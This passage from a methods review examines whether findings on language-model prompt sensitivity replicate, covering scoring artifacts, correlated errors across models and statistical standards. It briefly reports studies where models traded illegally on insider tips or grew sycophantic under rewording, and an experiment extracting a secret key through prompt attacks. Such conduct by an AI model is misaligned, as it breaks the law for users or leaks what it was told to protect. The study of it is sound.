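A replication rate would also depend on what counts as success. Re-reading helped two of six models, which supports the claim that the technique can help but not the claim that it helps all models. Emergent misalignment replicates if success means that it occurs at all, but not if success means that 20% of answers are misaligned. To calculate a meaningful rate, researchers would need to set one rule for success in advance and apply it to papers drawn at random from a defined list.

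## Is sensitivity to wording a fact about models or about how answers are scored?

Researchers who retest an effect on new models often keep the original scoring rule. If that rule rejects correct answers that aren't worded as expected, rewording the prompt can change a model's score even though its answers are still correct. Every model scored by that rule may then look sensitive to wording.

### Punctuation and a 76-point gap

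Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. They varied capital letters, spaces, the punctuation after labels such as "Passage", and whether answer options were marked with letters, digits or Roman numerals. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with about 1,000 questions each. The six models were three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon 7B and GPT-3.5.

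With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap reported in the abstract was 76 points, in Llama 2 13B. A search over 320 formats found a gap of 87.6 points in a compressed version of Llama 2 70B. Chance inflates best-to-worst gaps, but with 1,000 questions it would produce a gap of at most about five points between ten formats.

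The formats that worked well differed between models. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Sclar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Their main method, probability ranking, counts the valid answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. The other method, prefix matching, lets the model generate text and accepts the output only if it begins with the expected answer. Prefix matching gave much larger median gaps, of 12 to 28 points depending on the model. They attributed part of the increase to outputs that contained no valid option.

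In one task, the model had to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage involved. The paper lists the same two formats under both scoring methods, apparently for the same model.

| Labels in the prompt | Probability ranking | Prefix matching |
|---|---|---|
| "passage:" and "answer:" | 4.3% | 61.2% |
| "passage" and "answer" | 82.6% | 33.2% |

Removing the colons raised accuracy by 78 points under the ranking method but lowered it by 28 points when the model wrote its answers. With the colons, the ranking method gave a score of 4.3%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain that result. If the model could write the right answer 61% of the time with the same format, the ranking method badly underestimated it.

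### Marking the meaning of an answer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. In an invented example of how this can happen, a model is asked "Which gas do plants take from the air to make food?", and option B is carbon dioxide.

| End of the prompt | Model's answer | Must be exactly "B" | Marked by meaning |
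|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | B | Right | Right |
| "Your response:" | Option B, carbon dioxide | Wrong | Right |
| "Which gas is it?" | It is carbon dioxide. | Wrong | Right |

Ranking options by probability, which Hua and colleagues call likelihood scoring, can go wrong in a different way. One of their prompts asks the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. That reply starts with "I", so the model may give every option letter a tiny probability as the first word. The letter with the highest of these probabilities may not be the one the model would choose in its full reply.

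The team tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They wrote 12 prompt templates for each of six datasets on science questions, mathematics, stories and short factual questions. They compared the older scoring methods with an LLM judge, a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and classifies the two answers as matching or not.

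On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also says that the judged scores had a range of 17 points, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. The range was probably 1.7.)

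The judge also made model rankings more stable. The table shows the average correlation between rankings from different templates, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Dataset | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

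The fairest comparison is between the first two columns, because adding clearly stronger commercial models makes any ranking more stable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the order of the four open models still changed considerably between templates.

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, because newer ones might no longer have a weakness that was real in 2023. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral 7B. This suggests that scoring inflated some of the early findings too. But the team did not rerun the 53 tasks from 2023, and its templates changed the instructions as well as the punctuation, so it has not shown how much of the 76-point gap would remain.

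### What the judge can hide

On the multiple-choice datasets, the model wrote an answer, which may have included some reasoning, only when the judge did the scoring. Likelihood scoring uses no written answer, so the greater stability with the judge could come partly from letting the model write. The mathematics and story datasets isolate the effect of scoring better because the model wrote answers under both methods. On the stories, the correlation between rankings rose from 0.59 to 0.87 with the judge. On mathematics, it was 0.96 under both methods because the rule-based marking already accepted equivalent expressions.

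A judge that ignores format can also miss failures that matter in practice. If a program needs a single letter and the model returns a sentence, the program may break even though the sentence is correct. Rigid matching measures this failure, but reporting it as a loss of knowledge is misleading.

The model that judges the answers can also add variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when Gemini itself was the judge, and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini was. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models chose between pairs of answers under two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge preferred the same answer under both sets on eight of ten questions, and the other on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking one against a reference. In Hua and colleagues' study,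 the judge agreed closely with people (0.92 after correction for chance).

The main limitation is that a standard deviation of average accuracy cannot show how many individual answers changed. For each dataset, three students also marked one model's answers to 50 questions, each asked with 12 templates. On 73% of questions, all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues call this agreement high, and consistency over 12 templates is a demanding standard. Still, on 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. The models ran without random word choice, and people marked the answers, so neither run-to-run noise nor rigid answer matching explains these changes.

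### Steady averages and changing answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured this pattern more thoroughly, although they added irrelevant text instead of rewording the question. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question and tested eight models on four datasets. A language model marked the answers against a reference, so rigid matching cannot explain the results.

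They ran each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly in each case. They then averaged the absolute change across all questions and subtracted the run noise, which they estimated by comparing runs without the extra text with one another. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the measured change was 6.5 points, of which 2.2 were noise. The table gives corrected figures for four of the models on that dataset.

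| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question, ignoring direction | Average drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 points | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its chance of a correct answer fell by about 20 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Selecting the worst tenth can exaggerate the drop (the winner's curse), so Zhang and colleagues also selected those questions using half of the runs and measured the drop in the other half. The drop was 23.5 points, so selection does not explain it.

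The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes were on average uncorrelated between pairs of models, although each model's own changes were fairly repeatable, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.87 between random halves of its runs. A replication on a second model would therefore confirm that irrelevant text changes some answers, but not that a particular question is vulnerable.

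These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible. When they told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its average change per question fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the drop on the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4.

### Does the problem disappear once a model masters a task?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that accuracy and consistency were closely linked in nine open models, and concluded that robustness emerges once models master a task and that researchers may need to study it less as a separate property. They used 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to answering very hard science questions.

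The researchers' method probably makes models look less consistent than they are. Some of the 24 forms of each question differed only in temperature, so part of the inconsistency is random variation between runs. The researchers also compared answers as exact text, ignoring only capitalisation and surrounding spaces, so "B" and "B." would apparently count as different answers.

They also found that the choice of perturbation explained at most about 0.5% of the variation in scores, and concluded that perturbations act like arbitrary noise. This fits the results for irrelevant text, where gains and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out.

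As further support, they cite a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and robustness on an existing test of reading tables. That test measures robustness by how much a model's score on a question varies, so a model that always fails counts as robust. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness score (63%). The link between accuracy and robustness can therefore fail to hold for the least accurate models.

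Kelly and colleagues tested models on questions that most people find easy. When a question counted as correct only if all 16 answers were right (four runs on each of four variants), the five best models' average fell to 86%, and weaker models' scores fell far more.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
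| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Part of this gap is arithmetic, but it also depends on whether the model tends to fail variants of the same question together. Gemini 4 Carbon was right four times in a row on 93.8% of individual prompts. If it passed or failed each group of four variants as a whole, depending on whether it had the underlying skill, it would get all 16 answers right in about 94% of groups. If its failures on the four variants were independent, the figure would be 77.4%. The actual figure was 80.5%, much closer to independence, so failing one variant was only a weak sign that the model would fail the others.

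Scoring explains little of this. A language model marked the answers against a reference, and another model audited the answers marked wrong and found that only 3% might be acceptable. Refusals matter more for Claude Opus 5.5, whose score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and answers cut off by the length limit counted as correct.

However, the test measures more than sensitivity to wording. Most of its prompts include a picture, and misreading the picture accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The variants can also use different pictures or have different correct answers, so some may be harder. Different models did tend to fail the same variant, whereas in the experiment with irrelevant text each model had its own weak questions. People got only 90.8% of the original prompts right on a single try, and nobody tested them on the other variants.

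The results support the claim that more accurate models are usually more consistent, but not the suggestion that robustness needs less measurement. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right. A researcher who looked only at average accuracy would miss most of the larger gap.

### Reworded safety tests

Many safety tests measure how a model behaves and have no answer key. Opinion questions present the same difficulty, so *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) checks whether a model keeps its own answer when the question changes form. Two small projects have done something similar with safety tests.

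The first test used a scenario in which the model manages a firm's investments, receives a tip about a secret merger and decides whether to trade on it illegally. The researchers wrote 36 variations, which changed names, formatting or wording, and ran each one 300 times on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b consistently refused to trade. The other four models were highly sensitive to the changes. Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 43% of runs when the firm was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management.

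With 300 runs per version, each rate has a standard error of at most 2.9 points, so random variation between runs cannot explain a 45-point difference. Rigid answer matching is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers were measuring a decision to trade. The study shows that small changes can reverse these models' behaviour in one scenario, but all 36 variations came from that scenario, so it provides almost no evidence about how often this happens in others.

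The second project covered more models and tests but measured each effect much less precisely. It applied 26 kinds of rewording to tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy on 14 models. The researchers expected rewording to affect more capable models less, and changes of tone or framing to matter more than typing errors. The data did not clearly support either expectation, and the size and direction of the effects varied across models and tests.

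Some of that inconsistency is probably noise. The project started from only seven prompts and ran each reworded version four times. On two of the tests, each model's score for a given rewording came from eight yes-or-no judgements, so changing one judgement moved the score by 12.5 points. Models, especially the less capable ones, became more sycophantic when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical. This was the clearest pattern, but the researchers warn that it is one result picked from many and that a few weak Llama models largely drive the link with capability. Calling a situation hypothetical also arguably changes the question, so a different answer isn't necessarily a failure of robustness.

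### What a new model cannot test

Testing more models can't reveal a flaw in the scoring rule or the questions if every test shares them. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, three of the four open models varied far more on ARC-Challenge under likelihood scoring than with the judge. A researcher who used likelihood scoring on one of those three models and then on the other two would have counted two successful replications of an effect that came mostly from the scoring.

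Changing the scoring rule tests whether the effect is in the model's answers or in the marking. Researchers can often do this without running any model, by marking stored answers again. Likelihood scoring leaves no written answers to mark, so checking it requires new runs. That method also causes problems outside tests of knowledge. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) had models answer surveys as if they were particular people, and changed the labels and order of the answer options. Answers agreed poorly between versions when they were based on token probabilities, and agreed best when the model wrote its answer or picked from a restricted list.

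Changing the dataset tests whether the effect depends on the subject or difficulty of the questions. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) applied the same perturbation to three health datasets. Mistral 7B changed between 15% and 38% of its answers, depending on the dataset, while Llama 3.1 8B changed between 5% and 11%. A study using only one of these datasets could have made Mistral look moderately or severely unstable. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), accuracy varied with the prompt on every task except repeating strings of digits, which the models had almost mastered. Using that task alone, a researcher could have found no sensitivity to wording, however many similar models they tested.

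Sensitivity to wording is partly a fact about models and partly a product of scoring. It is doubtful that the very large gaps in average accuracy reported in 2023 reflect the models themselves, unless someone replicates them with a scoring rule that recognises correct answers in any form. There is better evidence that wording changes individual answers, because these changes remain when people or language models grade answers by meaning. A replication that reports only average accuracy cannot confirm or refute these changes.

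## How many models make a replication when models resemble one another?

Even when the questions and scoring are sound, the support for a claim about language models in general depends on how many models were tested and how closely related they are. The calculations resemble those for a sample of questions, but with much smaller samples, because a researcher can easily ask 1,000 questions but can rarely test that many models.

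### What success in every model can establish

Suppose a researcher draws k models independently and at random from a large population, and the effect appears in all of them. If a share q of the population lacks the effect, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Models tested, all showing the effect | Share of the population that may still lack it |
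|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

An effect that appears in three models out of three could still be absent from most models. If nine of ten models show the effect instead of all ten, the upper bound on the share of models without it rises from 26% to 39%.

These figures are upper limits, not best guesses, and an effect found in all three models tested is probably fairly common. They also depend on the researcher having classified every model correctly. If each model answered only 50 questions, some of the apparent successes could be due to chance.

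### Models with common ancestors

Treating models as independent draws is unrealistic because developers build many of them from existing models. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) analyses about 1.86 million model entries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, with 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models. One experiment in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) used 143 models from a single family, Qwen 2.5-7B.

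Models' names and developers do not reliably show whether the models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the parameters of two models to test whether they were trained separately. It examined 21 public models with the same architecture, which came from six separate starting points. The test also indicated that a leaked model from the French company Mistral was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. A researcher counting companies would have counted them as two independent models. Because the test needs the parameters, outsiders cannot apply it to closed models.

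If every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between their effects, averaging over k models is only as precise as averaging over this many independent ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The design effect for questions that share a template also applies to models. If the correlation ρ between models is 0.3, 25 models provide about as much information as three independent ones. Five models from separate families, with a correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to about three and a half. Adding models cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 3.3 for a correlation of 0.3, because whatever the models have in common does not average out.

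As a rough guide, the effective number can replace k in the earlier bound. If all 25 related models show an effect, up to about 63% of the population may still lack it, compared with 11% if the 25 models were independent.

Which correlation between models to use depends on the claim. Suppose all the models built in 2026 are unusually sensitive to paraphrasing because their developers used similar training data. This shared sensitivity doesn't weaken a claim about 2026 models, because it is part of what the claim describes. But it makes those models a poor sample for a claim about language models of any year, however many of them a researcher tests.

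Results may also be correlated mainly within model families. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) tested 50 open models, but they came from only six families. If the families were of equal size and unrelated to one another, and effects within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 models would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. A model from a seventh family would then add more information than another from the first six.

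### How often models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies have measured how similar models are by comparing their errors. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used the published answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

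Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for signs of such hidden similarity in 38 models from 20 providers. They measured how well two models' answers to open-ended prompts compressed together, since texts with a similar structure compress better as a pair. Models whose answers compressed better together more often chose the same wrong option on ten other tests. The average correlation was modest, about 0.2 after allowing for accuracy and meaning. The 38 models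 form 703 pairs, but each model belongs to 37 of them, so they calculated their uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs.

Other researchers have calculated effective numbers from error correlations. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The last row of the table comes from applying the same formula to that paper's correlations.

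| Task | Models | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Classifying software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Choosing models from different families makes their errors only somewhat less correlated. In Kohli's data, the average error correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. The comparison is weak because only two pairs were from the same family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) covered 15 open models from five families and found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them. These figures come from classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict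 whether a claim is true, so they may not match the correlations in written answers.

The low effective numbers of independent models matter most when people combine models' answers by vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

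These numbers are only suggestive evidence about replication. Models can make the same errors because a question is hard for everyone or because its answer key is wrong, and neither makes them respond alike to a perturbation. People make correlated errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to only four to six independent ones on the same kind of task. Two models that fail the same questions can also react differently to a change in the prompt. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang added irrelevant text, the resulting changes on individual questions were on average uncorrelated between models.

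The formula should use the correlation between the models' overall effects, such as their drops in accuracy after paraphrasing, but none of these studies measured it. Measuring it would require testing several models from each of several families and comparing how much the effect varies within and between families. Until someone does this for a given perturbation, any claim that 25 models are equivalent to three independent ones, or to seven, is an assumption.

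### Same accuracy, different conclusions

Models with correlated errors can still disagree often. If two models are each right on 70% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, exactly one of them is wrong on about 26% of the questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that models of similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of MMLU-Pro questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

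Yang and Wang then tested whether such disagreements change research conclusions. They took two published studies in which people had classified or graded texts, had eight models do the same task, and repeated the original analysis with each model's labels.

One study was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. When people graded the essays, the programme's effect on pupils' writing was 0.44 on a standardised scale. When each of the eight models graded them, the effect was always positive and significant but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. A researcher using any one of the models would have got the direction right but underestimated the benefit.

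The other study concerned economic news on Russian state television. According to the human coders' labels, the coverage linked Russian officials to good news more often than to bad, by about 24 percentage points. Two of OpenAI's open models reproduced this result, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the opposite one. Gemma's result in the reading study had been the closest of the eight to the human graders' result, so its success on one dataset did not predict success on the other.

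A researcher who ran the Russian study on just one of its eight models, picked at random, would have had a 75% chance of missing both models that reversed the result. With three models, the chance would still have been 36%. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also found that the choice of model-based measure could reverse the sign of a result, and warned that comparing one or two models is not enough.

### From an average to a prediction for the next model

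A count of successes ignores how large the effect is in each model. A random-effects model uses the sizes. It describes the effect measured in model i as

measured effect = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average effect in the population of models, uᵢ is how far model i's true effect lies from that average, and eᵢ is the error from testing a limited number of questions. The variance of the uᵢ, written τ² (tau squared), is the heterogeneity. More questions reduce eᵢ but leave uᵢ unchanged.

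In an invented example, a researcher paraphrases 1,000 questions and measures the drop in accuracy in six models.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

If about 12% of each model's results change, each drop has a standard error of 1.1 points. The six drops average four points and have a variance of 5.2. Sampling error accounts for 1.1², or about 1.2, of that variance. The remaining 4.0 or so is heterogeneity between the models' true drops, which gives an estimated standard deviation of two points.

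The standard error of the average is √(5.2/6), or 0.93 points. With only six models, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96, so it runs from 1.6 to 6.4 points. The p-value is about 0.008, so by the usual standard, paraphrasing clearly lowers accuracy on average.

A prediction interval answers a different question, which is what the true drop might be in a seventh model from the same population. It combines the uncertainty of the average with the variation between models. *Precision Mental Health* (2025) gives a common formula:

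average ± t × √(standard error² + τ²)

The multiplier t depends on the number of models minus two, because the researcher estimates both the average and the heterogeneity. For six models it is 2.78, and the interval is 4 ± 6.1, or −2.1 to 10.1 points. All six models did worse after paraphrasing and the average loss is clearly above zero, but a seventh model could plausibly lose ten points or gain two.

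Much of that width reflects uncertainty about the average and standard deviation more than real differences between models. If the average were known to be four points and the standard deviation two, 95% of models would have drops between 0.1 and 7.9 points, and about 2% would have no drop. But with six models, the standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 5.5. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own six models when it treats them as a sample from a wider population.

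If 30 models had the same average and spread, the interval for the average would narrow to between 3.1 and 4.9 points, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.2 to 8.2. The prediction interval shrinks at first as models or datasets are added, but it cannot become narrower than the real variation among them. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), which applies this method to datasets, states less exactly that the interval does not shrink as datasets are added. The study labels a result "generalisable to new datasets" if it is significant under the random-effects model. This rule is lenient, because the average in the six-model example is significant even though the prediction interval includes zero.

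The prediction interval becomes unreliable with very few models. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) found in simulations that its intervals typically reached 95% coverage only with more than three studies. Methods that ignored the uncertainty in the heterogeneity usually had coverage below 95%.

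The simple calculation also assumes that the models' sampling errors are independent. They are not independent if all six models answer the same questions, and the interval for the average will then be too narrow.

### Published models of models

Researchers often use statistical models that let baseline performance vary between language models, but not the effect being studied. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) looked for prompts that improve product recommendations whatever the language model. Its analysis gave each language model its own baseline accuracy but assumed that a given prompt had the same effect on all of them. Such an analysis can find prompts that work well on average, but it cannot show that they work regardless of the language model, because it already assumes this.

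The remedy is to let the effect itself vary by model, which statisticians call a random slope. *DEPART* (2026) does this for one predictor when comparing seven models across 54 languages.

Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, also did so, and they published enough figures for a reader to calculate a prediction interval. They gave five models 607 new mathematics problems, with five attempts at each, and examined whether longer problems caused more failures. On average, a problem about 2.7 times as long had a failure rate 11.8 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 3.7. (This is a correlation, since longer problems may simply be harder.)

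This effect has a standard deviation between models of 7.7 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average effect, although Cabrera and colleagues describe the corresponding variance, 0.006, as very small. The 95% prediction interval for a sixth model runs from roughly −16 to +39 points. Their p-value of 0.001 appears to come from a normal distribution, which suits large samples. The t-distribution is more appropriate for five models and gives a p-value of about 0.03. The average effect is still significant, but the evidence that length matters to models in general is weaker than it would be with a p-value of 0.001. Cabrera and colleagues caution that their results are specific to these five models.

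### Estimating the size of a study from a pilot

*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) offers a way to calculate, before a study begins, how many models or datasets will be enough. It defines external validity as the probability that two independent studies of the same size would reach similar results.

Whether two results count as similar depends on the research question. A researcher looking for the best system needs to compare only the top of each ranking, but comparing all the systems requires the whole order. The researcher expresses this choice as a kernel, a function that scores how alike two results are. The method uses the kernel to calculate a distance between the results of two studies. A study is valid enough if that distance stays within a chosen tolerance in, say, 95% of repetitions.

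The researcher starts with a small pilot and repeatedly draws pairs of imitation studies from its results. The distance between two studies shrinks with the square root of their size, so the researcher can extrapolate from small studies to the size that meets the tolerance. If that size exceeds the number of experiments already run, they run more and repeat the calculation.

In a simulated example, Matteucci and Neumann compared methods for preparing data, adding ten datasets at a time. After 20 datasets, they estimated that 13 would have been enough, so they could have stopped there. The estimate was 12 after both 30 and 40 datasets. A study of 13 datasets had an external validity of 97.5% when they checked it against all 40.

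They also applied the method to published results for 45 language models. On some tasks, external validity was close to 100% no matter how few subtasks a study used. This can happen when most models fail nearly everything and therefore tie. Such a result will recur reliably but is little help in comparing the models.

Both examples ask whether a result would recur on new datasets or subtasks. A researcher planning a robustness study could apply the method to models instead. Each model in a pilot would provide one result, such as a ranking of ten prompt wordings, and the calculation would estimate how many models are needed for that result to recur. But the method requires independent draws, so ten related models would make the results look more repeatable than they are. Matteucci and Neumann also note that their estimates apply only to the pool of conditions in the study, unless that pool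 represents the wider population. A pilot of small open models therefore cannot show how many models a claim about commercial ones would need.

### Do models have to be a random sample?

These calculations assume that models are drawn at random, which nobody does. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* points out that the field has no agreed idea of a representative sample of models, and that the models available reflect particular research and commercial interests. This makes the intervals less trustworthy, but it hardly strengthens the case for generalising from a few models, because a convenience sample usually supports a general claim less well than a random sample of the same size.

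A random sample is possible for some claims, such as one that covers only the 20 models people use most. If a researcher draws ten of them at random and all ten show the effect, we can be 95% confident that at most three of the 20 (15%) lack it. For a large population, the same result would give an upper limit of 26%. Testing all 20 would remove this uncertainty.

A harder problem is that the population of models changes quickly. A prediction interval covers another model like those in the sample, but next year's models may be different. For example, step-by-step instructions have lost much of their effect on models that reason without being prompted to. A researcher can check for this by calculating the interval from older models and seeing whether the newest models' results fall inside it. If they don't, the interval is a poor guide to future models.

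A known mechanism can justify generalising from fewer models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* examines 1-back attention heads, components that help a model use the word fragment just before the current one. Using that fragment helps any program predict text, so similar models should all develop such heads. In nine separately trained copies of each of four small models, the heads emerged at about the same stage of training, though their position in the network varied. Testing one copy would therefore have given a good estimate of when the heads appear, but not of where. All the copies shared the same architecture and training data, so the result may not extend to other designs.

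Few mechanisms in robustness research are well understood. The best case is probably prompt repetition. The order in which models process text explains why repeating a prompt should help rather than harm, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. When the mechanism is known, researchers may need fewer models to establish the direction of an effect, but they can't infer much about its size.

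A trend with model size can also replace some of the testing of additional models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates prediction intervals for the scores of untested models, for example from the results of smaller models in the same family. But a robustness effect is a difference between two scores, often of only a few points, and an interval narrow enough to predict a score may be too wide to predict that difference.

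Finding a trend in the first place also takes more models than many studies have. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) notes that a rank correlation across 15 models has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. A correlation of 0.5 between model size and robustness would therefore not be statistically significant, even if all 15 models were independent.

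## What replication should be required before a general claim is accepted?

The two main checklists for research on language models set no minimum number of models, datasets or wordings. They leave authors and reviewers to judge whether the evidence matches the claim. Some recent proposals are more specific, but none covers everything needed to support a claim about language models in general. A workable standard has to combine these proposals with some calculation and require more evidence for broader claims.

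### What conferences ask of authors

Authors who submit to NeurIPS (2026) complete a checklist of 16 questions. One question is whether the paper reports error bars or significance tests for the experiments behind its main claims. According to the guidance, authors should state which source of variation the error bars capture. The guidance on limitations tells authors to consider whether they used only a few datasets or runs, but does not mention testing only one model.

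An author who answers "no" to a question on the NeurIPS checklist has to give a reason but does not usually risk rejection. The conference's example of an acceptable reason is that error bars would take too much computing. NeurIPS is stricter about scope and warns that reviewers will think poorly of a paper whose main claims do not reflect its results.

Authors submitting to the main conferences on language technology complete a similar checklist, ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. Its questions cover the number of examples in each dataset and whether a result is a single run, an average or the best of several. Authors may again answer "no" if they give a reason. Since 2025, these conferences have published the completed checklist with each accepted paper (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025), so readers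 can compare the answers with the paper.

The main error in the first study of rude prompts was that its significance tests compared runs instead of questions. Neither checklist would have revealed this, and the researchers could still have answered "yes" to the question about error bars.

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist, which gained a question about statistical significance in 2023 and detailed instructions in 2024. Recht accepts that it is worth checking whether a result is stable. The complaint is partly fair, because more instructions about error bars achieve little unless authors must also say which claim the error bars support.

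Conferences also influence whether researchers attempt replications. The NeurIPS (2026) guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track list replication studies as a type of contribution, and tell reviewers that negative results are valuable when the evidence is rigorous. The main track's reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) are stricter, and require a paper about a negative result to be surprising and to offer a deeper analysis of the result. A careful study that only failed to find a published effect might not qualify.

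### More specific proposals

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers and recommended that researchers limit their claims to the models they tested, unless they test a diverse and representative set and acknowledge the limitations. They did not say how many models such a set needs. They also asked researchers to report the exact version of each model, how they accessed it and on what date.

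One experiment shows why the model version matters. Researchers gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the next snapshot revealed it in 16.1%. A copy of the open model CodeLlama 7B with unrounded weights revealed it in 18.2% of attempts, and a heavily compressed copy revealed it in 69.5%.

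Timoneda and Vallejo Vera do give a number. Their benchmark-compare-harmonize approach, which they wrote for social scientists who use language models to label texts, has three parts:

- **Benchmark:** Train RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text instead of generating it, on labels from human experts.
- **Compare:** Run at least three open generative models from different developers and of different sizes, then train the best of them further on the task.
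- **Harmonize:** Repeat the final statistical analysis with each model's labels, and use a random sample of human labels to correct the remaining bias.

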